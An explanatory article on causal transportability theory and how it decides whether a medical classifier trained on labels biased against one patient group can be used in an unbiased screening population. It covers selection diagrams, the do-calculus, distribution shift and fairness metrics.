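# Transportability: when a model trained on biased data suits an unbiased population

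## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Transportability is the branch of causal inference that studies when a finding from one population also holds in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set it out for experiments, where a researcher measures a treatment's effect in one place and wants to infer its effect somewhere else. The same reasoning applies to predictive models, and it is relevant to the common worry that their training data carry the effects of unfair treatment.

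A clinic might train a model to detect a lung disease using ten years of chest X-rays, each labelled with the diagnosis a doctor recorded at the time. Doctors missed no cases in one group of patients, group 0, but in group 1 they missed a quarter of the true cases and recorded those people as healthy. The clinic now wants to use the model in a screening programme where a reliable follow-up test settles every diagnosis. The model makes few errors on old scans held back from training. Can the clinic conclude anything from that about how well the model will work in the screening programme?

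The example is invented, but real models raise the same concern. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that classifiers trained on large chest X-ray datasets consistently labelled ill patients from under-served groups as healthy. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a similar pattern in a newer, general-purpose model, whose underdiagnosis rate differed by around 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Gaps like these come from comparing a model's output with the labels in a dataset, so they don't show whether the labels are right.

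### What ordinary training learns

The scan is $X$, the recorded label is $Y$ (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), the patient's true condition is $Z$ and the group is $A$. The training data come from the source population and have distribution $P$. The model will be used in the target population, which has distribution $P^*$.

The standard recipe is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or ordinary training. It picks, from some family of functions, the one with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples:

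$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) show in *Fairness and Machine Learning* that if the loss is the squared error, the best possible score for a scan $x$ is the conditional probability $P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$, the share of patients with such a scan whom the records list as ill. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best yes-or-no rule is to predict "ill" whenever that share exceeds one half. Real training only approximates this, but more data and a flexible enough model bring it closer. $Z$ does not appear in $P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$.

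Suppose that in both groups, 60% of the patients whose scans show a certain faint shadow have the disease, and that the scan also reveals the patient's group. The records list 60% of these patients as ill in group 0, but only 45% in group 1, where a quarter of the cases are missing. An ideal learner outputs 0.60 for group 0 and 0.45 for group 1, so with a cut-off at one half it calls the group 1 patients healthy. If doctors miss group 1 cases at the same rate whatever the scan looks like, a true probability of $p$ becomes a recorded probability of $0.75p$, and the model makes the wrong call for every group 1 patient with $p$ between 1/2 and 2/3.

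The usual safeguard is to set aside a random part of the data before training and measure the error on it. A random split makes the test examples identically distributed to the training examples, meaning that both are draws from the same $P$. This is a good check on overfitting, where a model memorises accidents of its training set. It is no check on the labels, because the same doctors wrote both sets. For the group 1 patients with the shadow, the arithmetic comes out like this:

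| Model's answer | Error on held-out old records | Error in the screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy (what ordinary training learns) | 45% | 60% |
| Ill | 55% | 40% |

The worse of the two answers scores higher on the held-out records, so a team that used those records to choose between models would discard the better model.

This is consistent with the theory behind ERM, whose formal justification depends on the target distribution being the one that produced the training sample, as *Learning from a Biased Sample* (2022) points out. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) adds that scans collected after deployment lack verified diagnoses, so a clinic may have no way to notice that performance has dropped.

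Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) produced the same reversal on purpose in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*. They trained models to outline regions of faces in photographs, after shrinking the training outlines for a share of the women. When they raised that share from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the altered outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured against the correct ones. They call this the biased ruler effect.

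Test labels can also make a model look better than it is without being biased against any group. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) scored a model's outlines of the neck vertebrae against two sets of labels. The overlap score was about 0.97 against labels made by another model and about 0.89 against labels made by experts. Both models had learned partly from the same expert labels, so their outlines resembled each other more than either resembled the truth. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of breast density in mammograms, warns that choosing a decision threshold on biased labels can also hurt one group or all of them.

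The problem in the clinic is what *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) calls dataset bias, meaning any bias that a "perfect" model, with no error on its training data, would still reproduce. Algorithmic bias comes from the imperfections of an actual learner. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) extends the definition of dataset bias to a model that is also perfect on an identically distributed validation set, which is why validation on such a set cannot reveal the bias.

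More data fixes only one of these. With thirty group 1 scans of the right kind, the clinic's model might by luck estimate 0.52 instead of 0.45, and so classify those patients as ill. Thousands more scans from the same archive would bring the estimate down to 0.45, and the model would do worse in the screening programme.

Careless labelling is a milder problem than biased labelling. If a clerk flips each label with the same probability $e$ below one half, regardless of group, a true probability $p$ becomes $e + (1-2e)p$. This is above one half exactly when $p$ is, so the ideal yes-or-no answer doesn't change.

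### Causal diagrams

The 45% may instead be correct, because doctors missed nobody and group 1 patients with that shadow really do have the disease less often. The archive would contain the same scans, labels and group memberships, but the model would be right. This ambiguity is central to the argument of Jones and colleagues, who say that nobody can tell which model or which measure of fairness is appropriate without assumptions about how the data came about. Causal diagrams are a way to write down such assumptions.

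A diagram has an underlying structural causal model, which Barocas and colleagues describe as a program that generates a population from random noise, one assignment at a time. In their toy example, a person exercises regularly with probability 1/2. Someone who does not exercise becomes overweight with probability 1/3 and, independently, develops heart disease with probability 1/3. Someone who exercises develops neither condition. Pearl and Bareinboim define the model more generally as a set of background variables with a probability distribution, a set of modelled variables, and a function for each modelled variable that determines its value from its direct causes and the background noise. Each function stays the same unless an intervention targets it specifically.

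The clinic fits the same mould. Split the scan into $X_Z$, the features that the disease causes, and $X_A$, the features that group membership causes. The archive then comes from five assignments:

1. $A := U_A$
2. $Z := U_Z$
3. $X_Z := f(Z, U_1)$
4. $X_A := g(A, U_2)$
5. $Y := 0$ if $A=1$ and $U_3=1$, and otherwise $Y := Z$, where $U_3=1$ with probability 1/4

The $U$ terms are independent noise. The same program describes the screening programme, except that the fifth line becomes $Y := Z$. The diagram for each population has an arrow from each variable to every variable it helps to determine. The archive's diagram therefore has $Z \to X_Z$, $A \to X_A$, $Z \to Y$ and $A \to Y$, and the screening programme's diagram lacks $A \to Y$. Selection diagrams, the main tool of transportability theory, also mark where two populations may differ.

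One recurring pattern of arrows involves a **confounder**, which is a common cause of two variables. In the toy example, exercise is a confounder of being overweight and heart disease. Heart disease affects 1/6 of the whole population but 1/3 of the overweight, because being overweight is a sign that a person does not exercise. Rewriting the program to make everybody overweight leaves the rate of heart disease at 1/6. The association is useful for prediction, though neither condition causes the other.

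A **collider** is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed can make unrelated causes appear related. The standard example, due to Berkson, concerns hospital patients. Suppose two unrelated diseases each affect 10% of people, and a hospital admits everyone with at least one of them and nobody else. In the general population, having one disease doesn't change the chance of having the other. In the hospital, a patient without the first disease must have the second, while a patient with the first has only a 10% chance of having the second.

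Datasets do this constantly, since they contain only the people who got into them. Let the inclusion variable $I$ equal 1 for those people. Whoever analyses the dataset has fixed $I=1$, intentionally or not, and if $I$ is a collider the data will show associations that the wider population lacks. (Many papers write $S$ for this variable. In transportability theory $S$ usually stands for a selection node, a mark of difference between populations, which is another thing entirely.)

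**D-separation** turns these patterns into a general test. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables $C$ blocks a path if either of these holds:

- the path passes through a member of $C$ that is not a collider on that path;
- the path contains a collider that is outside $C$ and has no descendant in $C$.

If $C$ blocks every path between two variables, they are independent once $C$ is known. An open path permits an association without guaranteeing one.

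Jones and colleagues illustrate the rule with a diagram in which age causes both deafness and bladder cancer, and smoking also causes bladder cancer. Age and smoking are independent because the only path between them passes through bladder cancer, which is a collider. Among bladder cancer patients, however, they would be associated. Deafness and bladder cancer are associated through age, and comparing people of the same age removes the association.

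In the clinic example, the path $X_A \leftarrow A \to Y$ is open in the archive even when $X_Z$ is known. Group-related features of the scan therefore help to predict the recorded label, and ordinary training will use them. In the screening programme, the arrow from $A$ to $Y$ is gone and no path joins $X_A$ to $Y$, so those features provide no evidence of disease. Under the innocent explanation, they would still help to predict disease, because the arrows would run through the disease itself.

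### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between $P$ and $P^*$. The joint distribution factors as $P(X)P(Y \mid X)$ or as $P(Y)P(X \mid Y)$, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the usual definitions.

Under **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. For example, the new clinic sees older patients, but a given scan still means the same thing. A model that has learned $P(Y \mid X)$ remains correct, provided, according to Castro and colleagues, that the training data cover the kinds of patient who turn up later and the model is flexible enough to fit all of them. A model that is too simple fits best where training patients were plentiful. A common remedy is to weight each training example by $P^*(x)/P(x)$.

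Under **label shift**, also known as prior probability shift or prevalence shift, the frequency of the condition $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. This is a natural assumption when the condition causes the image, as a disease does. $P(Y \mid X)$ changes as well, which people often overlook, but *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) makes it explicit. Suppose a shadow appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, a patient with a shadow has an 80% chance of being ill if half of all patients are ill, but only about a 31% chance if one in ten is. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can easily correct for the shift by weighting the training examples by $P^*(y)/P(y)$.

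The third case is a **change in $P(Y \mid X)$** while $P(X)$ stays the same, called concept shift. Castro and colleagues call it annotation shift when the cause is a difference in labelling. This is the case in the clinic, where the same people have the same scans but the share with a positive label goes from 45% to 60%.

Recorded positives become more common here, as they can under label shift, but $P(X \mid Y)$ has changed too, because the old "healthy" scans included scans of ill people. No single reweighting by prevalence will therefore correct the model. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* rates this the hardest kind of shift for any learner, because nothing can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. Knowing the mechanism would help a great deal. If the clinic knew that doctors had missed exactly a quarter of group 1's cases, regardless of the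 scan, it could divide the group's scores by 0.75 and recover 0.60, but the archive does not contain the fraction missed.

### Calibration and the group fairness metrics

Researchers who audit a model for unfairness mostly compare simple statistics across groups, and three criteria are very common. **Demographic parity** holds when the model gives positive answers at the same rate in every group. **Equalised odds** holds when every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. A score is **calibrated** when it matches the frequency of positive outcomes, so that 30% of the people who receive a score of 0.3 turn out positive. Calibration by group requires this within each group.

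Barocas and colleagues prove that these properties conflict when the rate of positive labels differs between groups. A score calibrated by group then cannot satisfy demographic parity, and it can satisfy equalised odds only if it separates positives from negatives perfectly. In the clinic's archive, the rates differ only because doctors missed cases. The disease is equally common in both groups, and a score based on $X_Z$ alone that gave the true probability of disease would meet all three criteria in the screening programme.

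Calibration and equalised odds also depend on $Y$, so an auditor who computes them on the archive measures agreement with the doctors' records. Calibration is the easiest to satisfy. Barocas and colleagues show that the ideal score $P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$ is automatically calibrated for every group that the inputs identify, and that ordinary training often comes close to calibration without an explicit step to enforce it. The clinic's model would pass a calibration check on the archive, because group 1 patients with the shadow all score 0.45 and the old records list 45% of them as ill. In the screening programme, however, 60% of such patients have the disease.

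## How transportability theory decides what carries over

The clinic's archive cannot show whether the model's scores will hold in the screening programme, because that depends on which of the five assignments the two populations share. *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011) shows how to derive a definite answer from assumptions about what two populations share. It starts with a medical example, in which researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where they can observe people but cannot experiment.

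The trial measures $P(y \mid do(t))$, the probability that the outcome $Y$ equals $y$ if everyone received treatment $T = t$. In a causal model written as a program, $do(t)$ changes the line that sets $T$ so that it always assigns $t$, and leaves every other line alone. This probability usually differs from $P(y \mid t)$, the frequency of $y$ among people who chose to take $t$, since those people may be older or sicker than the rest. New York is the target, so the goal is $P^*(y \mid do(t))$, the same probability for New York's population.

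### Three trials and three formulas

Suppose New Yorkers are older on average, and the trial reports its results separately for each age $w$. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, New York's answer is the average of the Los Angeles results, weighted by New York's ages:

$$P^*(y \mid do(t)) = \sum_w P(y \mid do(t), w)\,P^*(w)$$

In an invented example, the treatment cures 30% of the young and 60% of the old. Half of the people in Los Angeles are old, so the trial there cures 45% overall. Three quarters of the people in New York are old, and weighting the same cure rates by New York's age mix gives 52.5%. Pearl and Bareinboim noted in their 2014 paper that demographers have made this adjustment for a century, and they wanted to know what makes it correct.

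Now suppose that nobody recorded age in either city. The trial instead recorded language skill $L$, which improves with age but affects neither the treatment nor the cure. In Los Angeles, 20% of the young and 80% of the old are skilled, so the cure rate in the trial is 54% among the skilled and 36% among the unskilled. A survey finds that 65% of New Yorkers are skilled, compared with 50% of people in Los Angeles. Reweighting by skill, as one would by age, gives a cure rate of 47.7% for New York, but whether that is right depends on why New York has more skilled people.

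| Causal story | New York cure rate | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The cities have the same ages, but young New Yorkers learn sooner | 45% | Use the Los Angeles average unchanged |
| New York is older | 52.5% | Weight by age, which nobody measured |
| Skill itself changes how people respond, and age plays no part | 47.7% | Weight by skill |

The trial results and the survey are the same in every row. A richer dataset would not necessarily help because, as Pearl and Bareinboim point out, any joint distribution of treatment, outcome and skill that could arise when skill is only a proxy could also arise when skill plays the role that age played in the first example. The correct formula can therefore differ even when the data are identical, and choosing it requires knowledge of the causes.

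The results for each skill level may fail to carry over even when the average does. For a New Yorker with skill $l$,

$$\begin{aligned}
P^*(y \mid do(t), l) &= \sum_w P^*(y \mid do(t), l, w)\,P^*(w \mid do(t), l)\\
&= \sum_w P^*(y \mid do(t), w)\,P^*(w \mid l)\\
&= \sum_w P(y \mid do(t), w)\,P^*(w \mid l)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line splits people by age. The second drops skill from the first factor, because skill adds nothing once age is known, and drops the treatment from the second, because treatment changes neither age nor skill. The last line uses the assumption that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. The other factor, $P^*(w \mid l)$, is the distribution of ages at a given skill level, and it differs between the cities if young New Yorkers learn sooner. If half of young New Yorkers are skilled, only 62% of skilled New Yorkers are old, compared with 80% in Los Angeles,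 and the cure rate among skilled New Yorkers is 48%, not 54%.

The third example concerns a biomarker $B$ that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the outcome. Take a drug that lowers cholesterol, with heart attacks as the outcome. The cities differ in how strongly cholesterol responds to the drug. The correct formula is

$$P^*(y \mid do(t)) = \sum_b P(y \mid do(t), b)\,P^*(b \mid t)$$

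Suppose that in the trial, 5% of the people whose cholesterol fell had a heart attack, as did 20% of the others. Cholesterol fell in 80% of those on the drug in Los Angeles, which gives an overall heart attack rate of 8%. In New York it falls in only half of those who take the drug, which gives a rate of 12.5%. Weighting by cholesterol levels across all of New York would be a mistake, because most people there aren't on the drug.

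This formula also assumes that no hidden factor influences both drug-taking and cholesterol. If health-conscious New Yorkers take the drug and also eat better, $P^*(b \mid t)$ mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of the diet. Hidden factors that influence both drug-taking and heart attacks do not bias the result, because the randomised trial already accounts for them.

### Selection diagrams

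Pearl and Bareinboim state such assumptions precisely with a **selection diagram**. They start from the causal diagram that the two populations share and, for each variable whose mechanism might differ between them, add a square **selection node** $S$ with an arrow into that variable. A mechanism here means the function that sets the variable or the distribution of its background noise.

The examples then look like this:

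- New York is older: $S \to W$, where $W$ is age.
- Young New Yorkers learn languages sooner: $S \to L$.
- Cholesterol responds differently to the drug: $S \to B$.

The argument for carrying a result over depends on the arrows missing from the diagram. In the age example, no selection node points to $Y$, which represents the assumption that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. An analyst who put a selection node on every variable would not be assuming any similarity between the cities, and would have to learn everything about New York from data collected there.

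A selection node's arrow points outwards, unlike that of the inclusion variable $I$. In their 2014 paper, Pearl and Bareinboim deal only with differences that exist in nature and leave differences due to sampling to a separate literature.

The value of a selection node is that it turns a comparison of populations into a question about one diagram. Let $S = s^*$ stand for New York. Then

$$P^*(y \mid do(t)) = P(y \mid do(t), s^*)$$

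and if $S$ makes no difference to the expression on the right, the cities have the same answer. D-separation can settle that without any data.

Transportability theory can decide what carries over only if the diagram is right. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) notes that the standard theory assumes two populations with the same variables and the same diagram, and a known set of mechanisms that may differ. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this takes more knowledge than drawing a diagram for one population. Comparing $P$ with $P^*$ can't replace that knowledge, because a change in one mechanism can alter the distributions of many variables downstream, and different mechanisms can produce identical distributions.

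### Deriving the formulas

Pearl and Bareinboim call a causal effect **transportable** if the source's observational and experimental distributions, together with the target's observational distribution, determine it uniquely in every model that fits the selection diagram. Two cases are easy. An effect is **directly transportable** if it is the same in both populations, such as the average cure rate when the only difference is that young New Yorkers learn sooner. It is **trivially transportable** if the target's own records and diagram are enough to compute it without the trial.

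Harder cases need the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain $do$. Let $V$ and $C$ be sets of variables other than $T$ and $Y$.

1. Rule 1 drops an observation: $P(y \mid do(t), v, c) = P(y \mid do(t), c)$ if $T$ and $C$ together d-separate $Y$ from $V$ after one deletes all arrows into $T$.
2. Rule 2 turns an action into an observation: $P(y \mid do(t), do(v), c) = P(y \mid do(t), v, c)$ if $T$ and $C$ d-separate $Y$ from $V$ after one deletes all arrows into $T$ and all arrows out of $V$.
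3. Rule 3 drops an action: $P(y \mid do(t), do(v), c) = P(y \mid do(t), c)$ if $T$ and $C$ d-separate $Y$ from $V$ after one deletes all arrows into $T$, and then all arrows into those members of $V$ that are not ancestors of $C$.

According to the main theorem of the 2011 paper, an effect $P^*(y \mid do(t))$ is transportable if and only if these rules can reduce $P(y \mid do(t), s)$ to an expression in which $S$ appears only as a conditioning variable, and only in terms without $do$. A term without $S$ is the same in both cities, so the Los Angeles data supply it. A term with $S$ but no $do$ describes what can be observed in New York without an experiment, so New York's records supply it. A term with both would require an experiment in New York.

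The age formula takes five lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
P^*(y \mid do(t)) &= P(y \mid do(t), s^*)\\
&= \sum_w P(y \mid do(t), w, s^*)\,P(w \mid do(t), s^*)\\
&= \sum_w P(y \mid do(t), w)\,P(w \mid do(t), s^*)\\
&= \sum_w P(y \mid do(t), w)\,P(w \mid s^*)\\
&= \sum_w P(y \mid do(t), w)\,P^*(w)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line applies the definition of $s^*$, and the second splits the population by age using ordinary probability. The third uses Rule 1, because the only route from $S$ to $Y$ runs through age when the arrows into $T$ are removed. The city is therefore irrelevant once age is known. The fourth uses Rule 3, because treatment cannot change anyone's age. The last line applies the definition of $P^*$.

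For the biomarker, the first three lines are the same, with $b$ in place of $w$. The fourth fails because the drug changes cholesterol. If no hidden factor influences both drug-taking and cholesterol, Rule 2 instead gives $P(b \mid do(t), s^*) = P(b \mid t, s^*)$, which is $P^*(b \mid t)$.

Pearl and Bareinboim call the condition for removing the city from the outcome term **S-admissibility**. A set of variables $C$ is S-admissible if $C$ and $T$ together d-separate $Y$ from $S$ after one deletes the arrows into $T$. The results for each value of $C$ then carry over unchanged. If the treatment does not affect $C$, the analyst weights those results by $P^*(c)$. If it does, the weights are $P^*(c \mid do(t))$, and the analyst has to show that these are transportable too.

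In the language-skill example, if young New Yorkers learn sooner, the path from the selection node to the cure is $S \to L \leftarrow W \to Y$. Skill is a collider on this path, so the path is closed unless we condition on skill. The empty set is therefore S-admissible, and the average effect carries over directly. Conditioning on skill opens the path, so the results for each skill level don't carry over. If New York is older, the path is $S \to W \to Y$, and only conditioning on age, $W$, could block it, but age is unmeasured. We can't estimate the effect from New York's records either, because age also influences who takes the treatment.

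If a selection node points only to the treatment, the treatment's effect carries over unchanged. New Yorkers may be much keener on the drug, but randomisation removes the influence of whatever makes people take it.

The derivations also show which measurements are worth paying for. Suppose the treatment changes $W$, $W$ changes $B$, and $B$ changes the outcome, while the cities differ in how $B$ responds to $W$. If no hidden factor influences both $W$ and $B$, the formula is

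$$P^*(y \mid do(t)) = \sum_b P(y \mid do(t), b) \sum_w P(w \mid do(t))\,P^*(b \mid w)$$

The only information needed from New York is the relation between $W$ and $B$. The Los Angeles researchers don't have to estimate how the treatment affects $W$, $B$ and $Y$ jointly, which would take far more data than estimating the pieces separately.

### The smallest case that fails

Let $T$ affect $Y$, let a hidden variable $U$ affect both, and let a selection node point to $Y$. This is the smallest diagram in which the effect of $T$ on $Y$ is not transportable. Removing either $U$ or the selection node would make it transportable. Without $U$, people in the target population who take the treatment are comparable with those who don't, so $P^*(y \mid t)$ gives the effect there. Without the selection node, the trial result carries over directly.

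*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) proves that the two together prevent transport by constructing two models that match on everything a researcher could measure but give different answers. In both models, all variables are 0 or 1, $U$ is a fair coin, and $T := U$. The symbol $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is 1". The source has $S=0$ and the target has $S=1$.

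- Model 1 sets $Y := (T \oplus U) \oplus S$.
- Model 2 sets $Y := 1$ if $S=1$, and otherwise $Y := T \oplus U$.

| Probability that $Y=1$ | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source, observed | 0 | 0 |
| Source, in a trial | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Target, observed | 1 | 1 |
| Target, in a trial | 1/2 | 1 |

In the observational data $T$ always equals $U$, so $T \oplus U$ is always 0 and the models look alike. A trial breaks the link between $T$ and $U$. In the source this has the same result under both models, but in the target it would leave Model 2 at 1 and bring Model 1 down to 1/2. Nobody may run that trial, so no amount of data can tell the models apart. (The published proof prints the last two values the wrong way round, but *SCM and meta analysis* (2021), a university teaching note, works through the same models and gets 1/2 and 1.)

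### Complete answers

The theorem does not show how to find the right sequence of rules. The 2011 paper gave a partial procedure, which looks for S-admissible sets and works back towards the treatment. In *Transportability of Causal Effects*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2012) gave a diagram where that procedure misses a valid formula. They also gave an algorithm that finds a valid formula whenever one exists, and their 2013 article sets it out in full.

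The algorithm, called sID, first discards variables that cannot matter to the outcome. It then divides the rest into blocks whose members share hidden causes, and checks whether it can compute each block's factor from the source experiments or the target's records. If it can compute every factor, it multiplies them and sums out the variables that aren't part of the question. If it can't compute a block's factor from either source, the diagram contains a structure that Bareinboim and Pearl call an s-hedge. Roughly, this is a small group of variables inside a larger one, where hidden causes link the members of each group, the treatment belongs only to the larger group, and a selection node points into the smaller. In the smallest s-hedge, the small group is $Y$ and the larger one is $T$ and $Y$.

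Bareinboim and Pearl proved that an effect is transportable exactly when no s-hedge exists for it or for a part of it. Their procedure is therefore **complete**, meaning that if it fails, no other derivation from the same diagram and data would succeed. These results assume no particular form for the causal mechanisms, but Pearl and Bareinboim note that further assumptions, such as the absence of interactions between causes, can justify more transfers. Even without them, it may be possible to put bounds on the effect.

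Later work extended the scheme to more kinds of data and intervention. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) argued that the usual practice of averaging many studies wastes information. A study whose population differs in age from the target population can't supply the overall effect, but it can improve the estimate of the effect at each age. *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments* (Bareinboim, Lee and colleagues, 2013) covered several sources in which researchers could experiment on only some variables. *General Transportability* (Lee, Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) proved the do-calculus complete for combining observations and experiments from different populations. In *General Transportability of Soft Interventions*, Correa and Bareinboim (2020) proved a corresponding result for interventions that change how a variable responds to its causes instead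 of fixing its value.

*Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) extends the theory to settings where one person's treatment can affect another person's outcome. It uses one selection node for differences between populations in who the people are and another for differences in how they are connected.

### From effects to predictions

The clinic wants its classifier to estimate $P^*(y \mid x)$, the chance of a label given a scan. This requires no $do$, because the clinic doesn't plan to intervene on the scan. Pearl and Bareinboim raised this version of the problem in 2011, and it is now called **statistical transportability**. The question is whether one can compute a statistical relation in the target from the full source distribution $P$, the diagrams, and target data on only some of the variables.

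The simplest answer follows from the definition of a selection node. If $X$ d-separates $Y$ from every selection node, then

$$P^*(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x, s^*) = P(y \mid x)$$

and a model that has learned $P(y \mid x)$ is right for the target without any adjustment.

The familiar kinds of shift differ in where the selection node $S$ points. Under covariate shift the diagram is $S \to X \to Y$. Conditioning on $X$ blocks the path, so the prediction carries over. Under label shift the diagram is $S \to Y \to X$. No choice of inputs can block the arrow from $S$ to $Y$, so the prediction needs correcting for the new prevalence. When a disease causes the image, a new scanner gives $S \to X \leftarrow Y$. Here $X$ is a collider, and conditioning on it links $Y$ to $S$. The new scanner therefore changes $P(X)$ and, in general, $P(Y \mid X)$ as well, so a change in $P(X)$ is not enough to make something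 a covariate shift.

In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018) call a predictor stable if it doesn't depend on any selection node. Their example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking causes lung cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves the pain. Hospitals differ only in their prescribing policy, so a selection node points to aspirin.

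Because the records don't include smoking, conditioning on aspirin opens the path from the selection node through aspirin and smoking to cancer, where aspirin is a collider. Conditioning on chest pain alone opens the same path, since chest pain is an effect of aspirin. The only stable model therefore uses no inputs and gives every patient the same score, the base rate of cancer. If the records did include smoking, a model that used smoking, aspirin and chest pain together would be stable, because conditioning on smoking blocks the path. Removing inputs therefore does not always make a model more robust, and adding one can help.

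Performance in the source is a poor guide to which inputs to keep. In an example from *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (2017), $X_1$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X_3$, and the two populations differ in the mechanisms of $X_1$ and $X_3$. The relation $P(y \mid x_1)$ carries over. But $X_3$ predicts $Y$ better in the source, so a method that selects inputs using only source data will choose it, and the resulting predictions in the target can be arbitrarily bad however large the sample.

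### Rebuilding a prediction from parts

When $P(y \mid x)$ changes, one may still be able to reconstruct it. Correa and Bareinboim (2019), in *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions*, describe an internet company that records which advertisement each visitor saw ($X$), whether the visitor bought the product ($Y$), and the visitor's age ($W$). Age influences both the choice of advertisement and the purchase. The company is expanding to a new country and wants to predict purchases there from the advertisement alone. In any population,

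$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_w P^*(y \mid x, w)\,P^*(x \mid w)\,P^*(w)}{\sum_w P^*(x \mid w)\,P^*(w)}$$

Each factor on the right belongs to one mechanism. If no selection node points to a variable, the company can use the source version of that variable's factor and drop the asterisk.

In a made-up example, half of a site's visitors at home are old. The site shows a video advertisement to 80% of young visitors and 20% of old ones. Of those who see it, 10% of the young and 30% of the old buy, so the purchase rate among all who see it is 14%.

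| What differs in the new country | What the company must measure there | Purchase rate after the video |
|---|---|---|
| Ages: 80% of visitors are old | $P^*(w)$, for example from a census | 20% |
| Advertising policy: 20% of the young and 80% of the old see the video | $P^*(x \mid w)$ | 26% |
| Buying habits | $P^*(y \mid x, w)$, so in effect everything | Unknown until measured |

Under the change of policy, the selection node points to the advertisement, so showing the video has the same *effect* on purchases in both countries. But the *prediction* nearly doubles, because the people who see the video are now mostly old. If the company had also used age as an input, $P(y \mid x, w)$ would have carried over in the first two rows but not in the third.

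Correa and Bareinboim show that applying a model to a new population can require fresh data on a variable that is neither an input nor the output of the model. Suppose $X$ and $D$ both affect $Y$, nothing else links them, and the model doesn't use $D$. Then $P(y \mid x) = \sum_d P(y \mid x, d)P(d)$, so a change in the distribution of $D$ can change the correct prediction for any $x$. $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same if only the causes of $X$ change.

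Sometimes the target needs no labels at all. Pearl and Bareinboim consider a classifier in a diagram where $W_2$ affects $W_1$, $W_1$ affects the class $Y$, and both $Y$ and $W_2$ affect the observation $X$. Only the mechanism of $W_1$ differs between the populations. With $\propto$ meaning "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one",

$$P^*(y \mid x) \propto \sum_{w_1, w_2} P(x \mid y, w_2)\,P(y \mid w_1)\,P^*(w_1 \mid w_2)\,P(w_2)$$

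The analyst has to relearn only how $W_1$ depends on $W_2$, which may be much cheaper than hand-labelling new examples.

Correa and Bareinboim turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm, Transport*. It breaks the desired prediction into factors and takes a factor from the source if no selection node points into it and the source data determine it. The remaining factors must come from the target, and the algorithm fails if the target data lack the necessary variables. They proved it complete, meaning that for a given pair of diagrams and list of variables measured in the target, it finds a formula for $P^*(y \mid x)$ whenever one exists.

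### Switching off an arrow

The clinic's two populations differ in a more drastic way than the cities do, because the screening programme's diagram lacks the arrow $A \to Y$ altogether. Selection nodes can represent this too. The 2011 paper considers a source that contains an arrow $X \to Y$ and a target that lacks it. Pearl and Bareinboim draw $X \to Y \leftarrow S$ and let $S$ disable the arrow in the target:

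$$P(y \mid x, s^*) = P(y \mid x', s^*) \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

The device works because a function can ignore one of its arguments. In the screening programme, the function for $Y$ can take the same arguments as in the archive and return $Z$. The clinic can therefore keep $A \to Y$ in the shared diagram and add $S \to Y$. Removing any other unfair pathway works the same way.

Pearl and Bareinboim's 2014 paper is more cautious about using a shared diagram. It says that a source diagram with arrows the target lacks needs a more elaborate representation, which it leaves aside. The shared diagram shows that the mechanism of $Y$ may differ, but not that a particular arrow is missing from the target, so it omits independences that hold there. A formula derived from the shared diagram is still valid, because a model with fewer arrows satisfies every independence that the diagram implies.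 Failure to derive a formula is less conclusive, because the missing information might have made the transfer possible. Correa and Bareinboim avoid some of this loss by giving their algorithm separate diagrams for source and target, and they explicitly allow a variable to have different causes in each.

In the clinic's case, the selection node points directly to the label $Y$, so no set of scan features can d-separate the two. The theory therefore does not justify using the archive's $P(y \mid x)$ in the screening programme. The clinic would need either verified diagnoses from the programme or the fraction of cases that the doctors missed.

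## The unbiased population as a target

The clinic's target is a real screening programme with a known procedure for settling each diagnosis. People who worry about a biased dataset often have no such target in mind, only a conviction that some of the patterns in the data shouldn't be there. Jones and colleagues proposed a way to define a target from that conviction, first in a 2023 preprint and then in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. They imagine a dataset with every unfair pathway removed, and call a model fair if it classifies perfectly on that dataset. This turns a question about fairness into one about distribution shift, which transportability theory handles.

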